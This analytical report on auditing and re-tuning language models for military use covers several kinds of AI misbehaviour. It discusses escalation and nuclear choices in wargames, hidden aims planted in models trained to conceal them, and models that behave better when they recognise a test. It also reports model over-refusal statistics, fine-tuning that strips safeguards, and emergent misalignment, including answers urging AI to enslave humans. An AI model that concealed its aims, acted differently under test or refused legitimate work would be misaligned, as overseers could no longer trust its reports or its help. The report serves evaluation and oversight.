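| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The figures give the share of each model's appearances in which it reached that level. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident made an already extreme choice worse. Gemini deliberately chose it once. No model chose any of the eight available concessions, even the smallest.

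GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. If the appearances were independent, a split that extreme would occur by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, as Payne acknowledges, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation.

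The result still matters for how armies test models, because military planning is full of deadlines. An auditor who had tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended crises could have called it cautious, perhaps even too passive, since it lost every such game against another model. Payne concludes that safety tests need to vary time pressure as well as scenarios and opponents.

### Why a simulated leader is a poor guide to real advice

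Payne's rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that escalated may simply have been playing well. In the instructions, Payne also described one leader as unpredictable and highly tolerant of risk, and told some players that their opportunity might not come again. How a model plays a part like this doesn't show what it would advise a real commander.

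Rivera and colleagues gave their invented countries conflicting goals, and say that different instructions or re-tuning could have made the models more or less prone to escalate. They call their study a proof of concept. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which rewording a prompt without changing its meaning led to different recommendations in wargames.

Few studies compare models with people. Unless officers play the same scenario under the same rules, a high escalation score might reflect the scenario more than the model. Payne cites a 2024 experiment by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a US–China crisis. Jensen and colleagues cite another wargame in which AI did not necessarily lead to escalation.

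The models in all three studies governed countries or recommended policy to them. A staff tool differs in that an officer would normally read its advice before anyone acted on it, which gives some protection. But Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to carry out a system's proposals with little thought, which would leave the system in charge in practice.

A ministry could make the test more like its own use of the tool by taking a past or planned exercise and asking for the kind of written advice the tool would give in service. Testers could run each problem with and without a deadline, and with the countries' names swapped. Officers could then rate the tool's advice alongside advice that other officers wrote under the same conditions, without knowing which was which. If the tool recommended force much more often than the officers did, or changed its recommendation when only the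 deadline changed, the ministry would have good reason to keep it out of planning.

### Searching for aims that someone planted

Ordinary tests measure what a model does when it has no reason to hide anything. To find out whether auditors could detect a hidden aim, researchers plant one in a model and ask auditors to find it without telling them what it is. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a team led by Samuel Marks of Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and to conceal this aim. Four teams with different access to the model investigated it, and three found the aim, according to Sheshadri and colleagues.

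Three out of four is encouraging, but the experiment involved only one model and a handful of teams, too few to show how much any kind of access helped. It was also hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer can't search for it again. Sheshadri and colleagues avoided this problem by using an automated investigator on AuditBench's 56 models.

The researchers made the 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Each model was trained either on sample conversations that showed the behaviour or on 40,000 documents that described it. Each was then trained not to confess, either by imitating evasive answers or by a stronger method, called KTO, that also penalised confessions.

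The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It questioned each target until it had written 25,000 tokens, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each model with each tool. In some configurations, another language model helped by writing many varied prompts.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access it needs | Success rate |
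|---|---|---|
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with help | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with help | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the model's answer, with help | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Summaries of 50 automated conversations | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's internal activity towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

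The three most successful tools don't require access to the model's weights, but they do require control over how the prompt is laid out. Ordinary chat services don't offer this, so a buyer of a vendor-hosted model would have to ask for it. Without help with prompts, the same three techniques succeeded in only about 35% of investigations, no better than chat alone. When the investigator had to use the raw-text tool unaided, it didn't try the tool at all in two thirds of the runs.

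The automated conversations came from Petri, an auditing program that works from preset instructions. Petri helped the investigator find a habit of deferring to users who were wrong, which was found in 41 of 64 runs with Petri and 17 with chat alone. But it made the investigator worse at finding a model that withheld information to protect animals, which was found in 37 runs with Petri and 60 with chat alone. Most of Petri's default instructions concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage. An army that relied on preset tests would mostly find the faults that the test writers had imagined.

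The way the behaviour was planted mattered as much as the tool used to find it. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of attempts on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training, where no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat. Nobody knows which of these groups a model with a real hidden aim would resemble.

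Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow re-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a model's internal activity, whereas a tendency that developed over the whole of training may be spread more widely. Their investigator also knew that there was something to find. Without that knowledge, an auditor of a real model may stop looking too early or mistake a harmless quirk for an aim.

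On the other hand, real faults may be easier to find than these tests suggest. The researchers trained their models to conceal their aims, but many models with natural faults have had no such training. A civilian model that flatters its users because people rewarded flattery will usually do it openly. A stronger investigator, or a human team with several weeks, might also do better than a small model on a fixed budget. Readers can therefore use the success rates to compare tools on these 56 models, but not to estimate the chance of finding an aim in Beam or GPT-5.2.

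### What internals add, and where they mislead

Interpretability tools translate a model's activations into something people can read. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the activations as a short list of "features", each ideally matching a recognisable concept. An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary words. Steering instead adds a fixed pattern to the activations so that people can see how the model's answers change.

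AuditBench includes a case where these tools clearly helped. Some of its models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a user raised specific legislation. For the version trained on documents, with the weaker training against confession, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat. It succeeded in 8 runs with the sparse autoencoder, which displayed features about AI governance and criticism of government that led the investigator to ask the right questions. It succeeded in 14 with the activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two prompting tools, which don't look inside the model.

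None of the white-box tools helped to find the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers, probably because they show only how a model processes the inputs auditors give it. The autoencoder and the oracle read activations from 50 general questions, and a bias that depends on who is asking may not appear in those activations if no prompt identifies the user as someone the model favours. The prompting tool that made the model write users' messages succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version, because the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. Auditors of a military model should examine its activations while it handles the places, units and allies it will deal with in use.

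These tools can also mislead auditors. When the researchers steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on false leads. A defence auditor who took such a confession as proof could reject a sound model. In another case, the autoencoder showed features about the format of programming problems, which were directly relevant because the model cheated on tests of its code, but the investigator failed to form the right hypothesis.

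On average, the five white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession, so they seem least useful on the models that are harder to audit. Their outputs were also so long and noisy that the researchers had to filter them in several stages before the investigator could use them. These results come from one family of models and an investigator that often used its tools badly, so a skilled human team might get more out of the tools. For now, an auditor can reasonably use a model's internals to decide what to ask next, but should report a finding only after reproducing it in the model's answers. An examination that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden aims.

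### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Tests often have telltale signs, such as invented countries, a neat moral dilemma or a tempting chance to cheat. A model that recognises these signs may behave better than it would in real use. It could do so without any plan to deceive, for example because training rewarded caution in prompts that look like tests.

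The error can also make a model look worse. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real consequences and never mentioned a simulation. Payne's models, however, played "State Alpha" and "State Beta", which a model could easily take for a game where a nuclear strike is just another move. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) reports the effect its title describes.

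Further training can make a model better at recognising tests. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that the recognition rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Testers usually detect recognition by checking whether the model's written reasoning mentions the test, so they can miss a model that recognises the test without saying so.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this could weaken a clean result. Suppose a model fails at a rate *p* in real use, recognises a share *q* of the tests and never fails on those. Testers will see failures at a rate of only *p*(1 − *q*). A run of 299 trials without failure, which would normally exclude a failure rate of 1 in 100 or more, now excludes only

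*p* ≥ 0.01 / (1 − *q*).

If *q* is 2%, the bound rises only slightly, to 1.02%. If *q* is 20.6%, the bound is 1.26%. If the model recognises nine tests in ten, the bound is 10%, and if it recognises all of them, a clean run gives no evidence about how it behaves in real use.

The model probably recognises some kinds of test more often than others. If recognition were random, the 20.6% rate would do little harm. But a prompt that gives the model an opening to favour a foreign power is both more likely to reveal a hidden aim and more likely to look like a test. If a model recognised every such prompt and none of the routine ones, the overall rate would still be low, and the audit would miss the aim completely. Clean results on tests for deception therefore lose more of their value than clean results on ordinary summaries, which keep most of it.

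Testers can make a test harder for the model to recognise by using real past jobs, with their spelling mistakes and irrelevant attachments, and by keeping the instructions identical to those in use. They can also give the model two versions of the same job, one that looks like a test and one that doesn't, and compare the answers. A difference would show that the model responds to signs of testing, but the lack of one might only mean that it recognised both versions as tests. Auditors who have the weights can try steering the model to act as if it were in use, a method Hua and colleagues developed in 2025. Steering may alter other behaviour, as the false confessions in AuditBench show, so testers would need another way to confirm any fault it reveals.

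### What a clean audit supports

As with a backdoor scan, the value of a clean search for hidden aims depends on how often the auditors would find one if it existed. Suppose the chance of a hidden aim before the audit was 5% (an invented figure) and the auditors never raise false alarms. If they would find such an aim 58% of the time, the rate for AuditBench's best tool, a clean search lowers the chance to about 2%. If they would find it 22% of the time, the average on AuditBench's hardest models, the chance falls only to about 4%.

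Auditors should measure how well they find hidden aims. If they are allowed to re-tune the model, some of them can plant aims in some copies and re-tune other copies harmlessly, while the rest search all the copies without knowing which is which. This gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for that team, using those tools on that model. The auditors have to report that these rates come only from planted aims.

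Suppose that a team has tested an open-weight model for summarising intelligence reports and found nothing wrong. It could justifiably write:

From 2 to 27 November, six auditors tested the copy of the model whose digital fingerprint appears in annex A, with the instructions and filters that the intelligence staff will use. They had the weights but not the training data. They drew 299 sets of English-language reports at random from the past year, and analysts found no serious error in the model's summaries. If the analysts missed nothing, and the model behaved in these tests as it does in real work, its serious-error rate on similar sets of reports is below 1 in 100, with 95% confidence. Attackers with the weights and ten working days failed to make the model drop or invent a fact by planting text in a report. The auditors searched for hidden aims and found none. With the same tools and the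 same time per model, they had found 11 of the 20 aims that colleagues planted in copies of this model, and had wrongly reported an aim in 1 of 10 harmlessly re-tuned copies. Aims that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones. The auditors consider a hidden aim less likely than they did before the audit, but they do not rule one out. These findings apply to summaries for analysts who have the original reports, not to planning or targeting, and they no longer apply if anyone changes the weights, the instructions or the filters.

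## Re-tuning the model for military work

A model that has passed its tests may still misread an army's abbreviations, not know the army's current doctrine, or decline questions that an ordnance instructor asks every week. The army can correct some of these faults without changing the weights. Any change to the weights means the earlier test results may no longer hold, so an army should begin with the lightest method that could work and use a heavier one only if tests show it is needed.

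### Four ways to adapt a model

Standing instructions are the lightest method. The software puts a page of text in front of every prompt. That text can set the layout of a summary, expand abbreviations, or tell the model to mark any figure it can't find in the reports. Staff can rewrite the page in minutes.

Document retrieval supplies facts that the model lacks. A program splits the army's manuals into passages and indexes them. When a user asks a question, a search program finds the passages closest to it in meaning and copies them into the prompt, and the model answers from them. The software can also show the user those passages. When a manual changes, staff replace the file, and the next answer can draw on the new edition. Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong passage or an outdated one. It also gives an enemy another place to plant text.

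Both methods cost little to run. In *EdgeRunner 20B*, FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025) assume that a typical question to a military chatbot carries 1,000 tokens of instructions and 2,000 of retrieved text. At the price they give for GPT-5, those 3,000 tokens would add about $23 a year for a user who asks 25 questions every working day. But neither method reliably changes behaviour learned in training. For example, a model that refuses to discuss fuses may still refuse when the fuse manual is in its prompt.

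LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. Most of a model's weights sit in large tables called matrices. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights, and full re-tuning can change all of them. LoRA instead adds the product of two thin matrices:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

Here *W* is the original matrix, *A* has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and *B* has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. The product *BA* has the same dimensions as *W*, but training adjusts only the numbers in *A* and *B*. There are 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 of them, or 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in *W*.

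The number 16 is called the rank. *A* reduces the 4,096 numbers that enter the matrix to 16, and *B* expands those 16 back to 4,096, which limits what training can add at this point. A rank of 16 is usually enough for a consistent change, such as a reporting format or a house style, but it may be too low for thousands of unrelated facts. A rank of 64 would let training add more, and would raise the share of trained numbers to 3.1%.

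The reduction matters because training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common set-up needs about 16 bytes for each weight it trains and 2 bytes for each weight it only reads. Fully re-tuning a model with 20 billion weights therefore takes about 320 gigabytes, or at least four chips with 80 gigabytes each. If LoRA trains 0.78% as many numbers, the total is about 43 gigabytes, and one chip may be enough. Fully re-tuning Beam, which has 501 billion weights, would take about 8 terabytes, or about a hundred such chips. These figures exclude the memory needed for the text the model is processing.

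The two thin matrices form an adapter, and removing it restores the original model exactly. An adapter works properly only with the model it was trained on, so an army that moves to a newer base model has to train and test a new adapter.

Full re-tuning can change every weight in the model. It can teach broader knowledge and new behaviours, but it can also do the most unintended damage to existing abilities. An army that has kept the original model file can go back to it, but it can't remove one unwanted behaviour and keep the rest of what the model learned.

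Continued pretraining returns to the first stage of training, in which the model learns to continue raw text. The army can train it on whole libraries of manuals, reports and signals without first turning them into questions and answers. The model can pick up a field's vocabulary and ways of reasoning, but the process can also weaken its behaviour as an assistant, so developers usually have to repeat some of the later training.

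The amounts of data in this table are rough, because they depend on the model and the task.

| Method | Data | Main cost | How to undo it | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and retrieval | A page of text, plus up-to-date documents | Staff time and slightly longer prompts | Edit the page or delete the document | Format, and the facts available for an answer |
| LoRA | Hundreds to tens of thousands of examples | Writing and checking the examples; one or a few chips for a small model | Remove the adapter | Style, format, terminology, some habits |
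| Full re-tuning | Tens of thousands to millions of examples | Several chips to hundreds, repeated runs, full retesting | Return to the original file and lose everything added | Knowledge and habits across a field |
| Continued pretraining | Often billions of tokens of raw text | The most computing, plus a new round of assistant training | Return to the original file and lose everything added | Deep familiarity with a field's language and content |

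The choice of method should depend on the errors testers recorded. If a model gives the wrong range for a howitzer and the right one is in a manual, retrieval is the obvious remedy, since training would only store today's figure in the weights. If it gets the facts right but can't produce an order in the required form after clear instructions, a LoRA adapter is worth trying. Full re-tuning makes sense when the gaps span a whole field, or when the model has to run on a machine too small to handle long prompts quickly.

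### What EdgeRunner 20B achieved

EdgeRunner AI, which supplies models for laptops and other machines without a network connection, has published one of the few detailed accounts of fully re-tuning a model for an army. FitzGerald and colleagues point out that an enemy can destroy a data centre or the link to it, and that secrecy rules keep much military work off public networks. They started from gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models.

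Language models did nearly all the work of turning military documents and websites into 1.6 million question-and-answer pairs. One model summarised each document. Another read the document piece by piece, with the summary for context, and wrote questions and answers about it. A third model then accepted each pair, fixed small faults in it, or rejected it. This makes a large data set affordable, but no person could have checked more than a small fraction of the pairs. At one minute each, checking them all would take one reviewer about 13 years of full-time work.

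FitzGerald and colleagues ran more than 40 full re-tunings to find good settings, and the choice of settings greatly affected the results. In three runs that differed only in the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, a tenfold increase made errors on an infantry test about 4.6 times as common and roughly doubled errors on a general military test. A contractor can therefore start with a good base model and good data and still deliver a bad product. The best results came from very small steps, large batches of examples and five to ten passes through the data. Adding machine-written reasoning to the examples made the model worse.

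They compared the re-tuned model with GPT-5, then among the strongest closed models, on four sets of military questions. Each model answered at three levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much reasoning it writes before answering. The table shows which model made significantly fewer errors.

| Test | Questions | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat arms (mainly infantry) | 180 | No clear difference | No clear difference | EdgeRunner 20B |
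| Combat medic | 446 | No clear difference | No clear difference | GPT-5 |
| Cyber operations | 142 | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| General military knowledge | 5,000 | GPT-5 | EdgeRunner 20B | EdgeRunner 20B |

Three wins, two losses and seven ties is impressive for a model small enough to run on a good laptop, but it is weaker support for the paper's claim of parity. A tie means only that the test couldn't distinguish the models, and small tests often can't. On the cyber questions at medium effort, EdgeRunner 20B made 39% more errors than GPT-5, and the result still counts as a tie. On the medical questions, it made 32% more errors at medium effort, which was also a tie, and about 69% more at high effort, which was a clear loss. An army would want to investigate the medical results before giving the model to medics.

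The paper reports the model's errors only relative to GPT-5's. A reader can't tell whether "39% more" means 14 wrong answers in 100 instead of 10, or 42 instead of 30, so nobody outside the company can check the model against a limit such as 1 serious error in 100. The company keeps the test questions private for national security reasons, but it invites US service members and civil servants to ask for an audit of them, and a defence buyer should take up that offer.

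The team made three of the four test sets with an adapted version of the process that produced the training data. They removed close duplicates, and three army officers with more than 45 years of combined service checked the questions, but the tests may still favour a model that has learned from similar documents in a similar style. EdgeRunner 20B had no wins on the fourth set, which covers cyber and was written from scratch by a former army cyber expert without AI.

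A buyer also needs to know how well unaltered gpt-oss-20b performs when it can search the same manuals, but the main military results don't include that comparison. If retrieval alone closed most of the gap, the army could skip the training and most of the retesting. EdgeRunner's product includes retrieval, so the company is well placed to run that test.

For ordinary questions, access is a stronger reason than price to use a small local model. FitzGerald and colleagues estimate that asking GPT-5 such questions would cost $249 per user per year. Heavier use would cost $6,273 a year for a user who gives an AI agent 25 multi-step tasks every working day, and $14,454 a year for a program that checks incoming signals every minute. Their estimate treats local use as free once the army has bought the machine, and leaves out the cost of training and testing. An answer of 2,625 tokens, the average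 length in their tests including the working, would take about 10 seconds on a desktop computer with a fast graphics card, 17 seconds from GPT-5 and nearly two minutes on a MacBook Air.

### Refusals after military re-tuning

Re-tuning on military documents barely changed the model's refusals. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, March 2026) tested 31 public models and 3 military ones on 221 questions. US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without AI. They chose questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a civilian model would probably decline.

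A program searched each response for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second language model decided whether the response was a refusal, a dodge or an admission of not knowing the answer. FitzGerald and colleagues had first used the judging model alone, but it labelled many full answers as refusals, apparently because the content triggered its own safety training. An army that uses one model to grade another on military topics should check for the same error.

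| Model | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% |
| EdgeRunner Medium (military) | 63.7% | 33.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% |
| EdgeRunner 20B (military) | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.0% | 97.0% |
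| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% |

DeepSeek R1 and GPT-5 Nano are at opposite ends of the range for public models. The percentages in a row don't add up to 100 where a model also gave evasive or blank responses, or responded that it lacked the information.

EdgeRunner 20B refused 96.7% of the questions, about the same as its base model's 97.0%. Training probably made little difference because the 1.6 million examples taught the model facts about doctrine and equipment but gave it no practice answering questions it had learned to refuse. A buyer who wants fewer refusals has to ask for that separately. A later modification of EdgeRunner 20B raised its answer rate to 69.5% but lowered its performance on other military tasks by an average of 2% in relative terms.

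The choice of base model may matter more than anything done to it afterwards. EdgeRunner Medium, which the company re-tuned from an open-weight model by the French firm Mistral, answered 63.7% of the questions. The study doesn't report how often the unaltered Mistral model answered, so the re-tuning may have contributed little. A setting can also affect the answer rate more than the difference between two vendors does. Grok 4.1 Fast answered more than three times as often with reasoning switched off as with it on.

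All the researchers work for EdgeRunner AI, which stands to gain if armies decide that ordinary models refuse too much, and they use the results to argue for deeper specialisation. The military task tests behind the 2% figure are private, like those in the earlier paper. Because the veterans picked questions likely to provoke a refusal, the 97% figure doesn't measure how often gpt-oss-20b would refuse in ordinary staff work.

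Willingness to answer is also a poor measure of fitness. The study counts a response as an answer whether or not it is right. Another of its question sets, written by a language model, has 1,047 questions, many of which use invented terms or have no possible answer. One asks for the weaknesses of "the carrier's" electronic warfare equipment without naming a carrier. A careful model would point out such problems, but EdgeRunner Medium answered 67.5% of the set and said it lacked the information for only 2.2%. DeepSeek R1, the most willing public model on the veterans' questions, is Chinese, and the War Department bars it from government systems.

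The veterans' questions also include nothing that a military model ought to decline, so a model that would help with any request at all would get a perfect score. But FitzGerald and colleagues want military models to keep most safety behaviour and lose only the part that obstructs missions. To test for that, an army needs one set of legitimate questions, with specialists marking the answers for accuracy, and another of requests that it wants the model to refuse, such as help with planning an attack on a field hospital or harassing a former partner. It should set a limit for each before training begins.

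### Models that vendors tune for government

With a closed model, the vendor does the tuning, and "tuned for government" can mean that it changed the standing instructions, the filters around the model or the weights. These changes require very different amounts of retesting. In the refusal study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned blank responses to 12.8% of the veterans' questions. FitzGerald and colleagues think a filter caused this. If so, Anthropic could fix it for a military customer without any training.

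The public record is vague about which kind of change the Pentagon has received. By February, Google and xAI had removed some restrictions at the level of the model, while OpenAI planned to offer the military the same ChatGPT that civilians use, with its usual guardrails, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) mentions months of security testing before the launch. By September, Vincent described the models on the platform as "government-tuned". If OpenAI changed ChatGPT's weights between February and August, a test of the civilian version would be weaker evidence of how the military one behaves.

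The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that the outlet obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. In 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes. All four contracts provide for "iterative refinement" of the companies' models for work such as intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. The Pentagon may give the companies mission briefings and sets of test questions for military uses. A February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract places company engineers with military units.

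Sharing test questions helps a vendor learn what its customer needs, but the vendor can then train on them, so the Pentagon would need to keep a separate set that no vendor has seen. The contracts also have the companies forecast the risks of their own products, which Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept is a conflict of interest. The companies do know their models best, so their forecasts are useful leads for an auditor, but not a substitute for one.

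The Pentagon also tried to specify how often a model may refuse. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract document that calls for "OpenAI Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation. The Pentagon says that no active contract contains the phrase. The version signed on 27 February has a section with the same heading, on testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out its text. The episode is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted minimal refusal rates, but it doesn't show whether the Pentagon got them.

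"Minimal refusal rates" is a poor specification. It sets no number and doesn't specify which requests the model should answer, and a model that never refuses anything would satisfy it. A workable clause would specify the test set, the share of legitimate questions the model must answer correctly, and the requests it must still decline.

In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), its account of the February deal, OpenAI says that it supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters and other safeguards, and does not provide "guardrails off" models. Cleared OpenAI staff stay involved, and the company can update the programs that watch for forbidden uses. This gives the public a check on military use that doesn't depend on the Pentagon. It also makes auditing harder, because the vendor can change part of the system after it has been tested.

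OpenAI also says the deal does not put its models on "edge devices", meaning machines in the field, because that could allow their use in autonomous weapons. EdgeRunner had already re-tuned gpt-oss-20b for such machines. The agreement's limits cover only the closed models, so they don't apply to gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI has released publicly.

A vendor's public documents may also describe a different model from the one a buyer gets. Anthropic publishes a "constitution" that sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. *We're Talking About Terms of Use, But the Issue is Embedded Judgment* quotes the company as saying that some of its models for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution". The essay predicts that armed forces will insist on auditing and influencing the later stages of training, where a model acquires its judgement. OpenAI was offering custom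 national-security models on "a limited basis" by June 2025, according to The American Bazaar (2025).

A buyer can still learn a lot about how a vendor changed a model without having the weights. Testers can send the same thousand prompts to the civilian and government versions and read the answers that differ. If the vendor says it only relaxed refusals about munitions, it needs to explain any differences in translations or in advice about allies. The comparison will miss any change that doesn't affect the answers to those prompts. Testers also need an interface for sending prompts automatically. One official told Vincent that GenAI.mil doesn't offer its users one, so someone with more access than an ordinary user has to run the test.

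### When classified data enters the weights

So far the Pentagon has mostly let language models read classified documents without training the models on them. A defence official told MIT Technology Review that it plans to go further, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train copies of their models on secret material inside approved data centres. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with clearance. The Pentagon would first train models on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to find out how much the training helps. Starting there is sensible because an army can't easily reverse the harms of training on secrets.

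Training makes a model more likely to produce the text it was trained on. If a dozen reports in the training data name the same informant, the model may give that name when someone asks about the informant's town, even innocently. Nobody can inspect billions of weights and certify that the name isn't in them. The army therefore has to classify the whole model at the level of the most sensitive document it was trained on. It can't move the model to a less secret network, even to write routine letters, and everyone who examines the weights, including outside auditors, needs clearance at that level.

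Even among people cleared to use a network, armed forces restrict secrets to those who need them for their work. Developers can't apply that rule to a model's weights, because nothing marks which number came from which report. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, gives the example of a model that reveals an agent's name to military users who lack the right clearance, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*. Output filters can catch names on a list, but are much less likely to catch a description that identifies the same person.

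Retrieval handles this better because the search program can check a user's permissions before it copies a passage into the prompt, so the model never receives what the user may not see. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* quotes the head of Unstructured, a company in this business, as saying that analysts can retrieve only what their job allows. He has a commercial interest in the claim, and it holds only if the permissions are right and nobody else can read the stored prompts. Deletion is also much easier with retrieval. Staff can remove a document from an index in minutes, but to be certain of removing it from the weights, they have to go back to a version from before the training and train again without it.

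Some material may still justify training. An analyst's skill in reading radar images, for instance, is hard to put into a passage that a search program could find. An army can limit the exposure by leaving the base model unclassified and confining the secret training to a LoRA adapter. For the 20-billion-weight model, an adapter with 0.78% as many weights would take up about 0.3 gigabytes. The army could keep a separate adapter for each group of users, load it only on that group's network, and destroy it if the project ended. While an adapter is loaded, the whole system is as secret as the adapter, and technicians must never merge it into the base weights.

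Before such a model goes into use, the army can measure how easily secrets can be extracted from it. The trainers add 100 invented agents to the training reports, each mentioned about as often as a real one. Testers who know the subject but not the names then try to extract the names in a fixed time. If they recover none, the army can be 95% confident that this team, in that time, could extract fewer than 3% of such names, which could still mean up to 30 from a list of 1,000 real agents.

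## Testing again after each change and watching the system in use

Re-tuning trains a model only to match its training examples, and nothing in an ordinary training run preserves behaviour that the examples don't cover. A model that refused to help with fraud may therefore help with it after re-tuning, even if no example mentioned fraud. Test results for the original weights are only a prediction of how the new weights will behave, so the army has to test the model again.

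### Harmless training that weakened safeguards

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how training on harmless data weakened the safeguards of two models that are now obsolete, GPT-3.5 Turbo and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. They collected 330 requests that broke OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies, 30 in each of 11 categories, and had GPT-4 score each response from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Then they trained both models on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. One pass through Alpaca raised the share of responses scored 5 from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

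Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning consistently weakened more than others, so an army that re-tested only whether its model refuses requests about weapons could miss the worst damage. Larger training steps generally did more damage, so a model needs new tests even if a contractor changes only the training settings.

Screening the training data for harmful examples won't solve this, because harmless examples can also weaken a model's safeguards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples weakened them severely. But the effect isn't inevitable. After training on 1.6 million military examples, EdgeRunner 20B refused almost exactly as often as its base model.

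*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that harmless re-tuning made models look safer or less safe depending on the benchmark and on who or what judged the answers. Training a model to answer only yes or no can also damage its ability to write coherent text, so its answers to a standard safety test mean little. The paper suggests rewriting the test in the format of the task. For a tool that gives yes-or-no advice on whether an order complies with the rules, testers could replace a request for help with shelling a field hospital with a question about whether a unit may shell one. *SafeTune* (2026), which presents a toolkit for checking and repairing re-tuned models, recommends using several benchmarks because a single one is unreliable.

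### Narrow training that changed unrelated behaviour

Training a model on a narrow task can also make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment that refusal tests can miss. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for. The retrained model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of selected questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. Some of these answers recommended violence, and others claimed that AI should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

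These models usually went on refusing openly harmful requests, so an auditor who repeated only the refusal tests would probably have passed them.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on the same insecure code in conversations where the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Neither set of models showed similar misalignment. They infer that the intent implied by the examples matters as well as their content. This is fairly reassuring for an army that wants to train a model on weapons manuals, although the experiment used code. Examples that present bad answers as good ones, such as out-of-date drug doses in a medic's handbook, are more of a concern.

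In *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025) measured emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and tried several ways of preventing it. They trained some copies of the model on sound answers and others on subtly harmful ones in four fields, then asked all of them general questions. Before training, 0.08% of the model's answers were misaligned.

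| Field of the training examples | Sound answers | Harmful answers | Harmful answers plus selected general examples | Harmful answers with preventive steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.34% | 4.01% | 0.30% | 0.08% |
| Law | 0.33% | 25.29% | 0.79% | 1.00% |
| Medicine | 0.00% | 19.75% | 1.48% | 0.17% |
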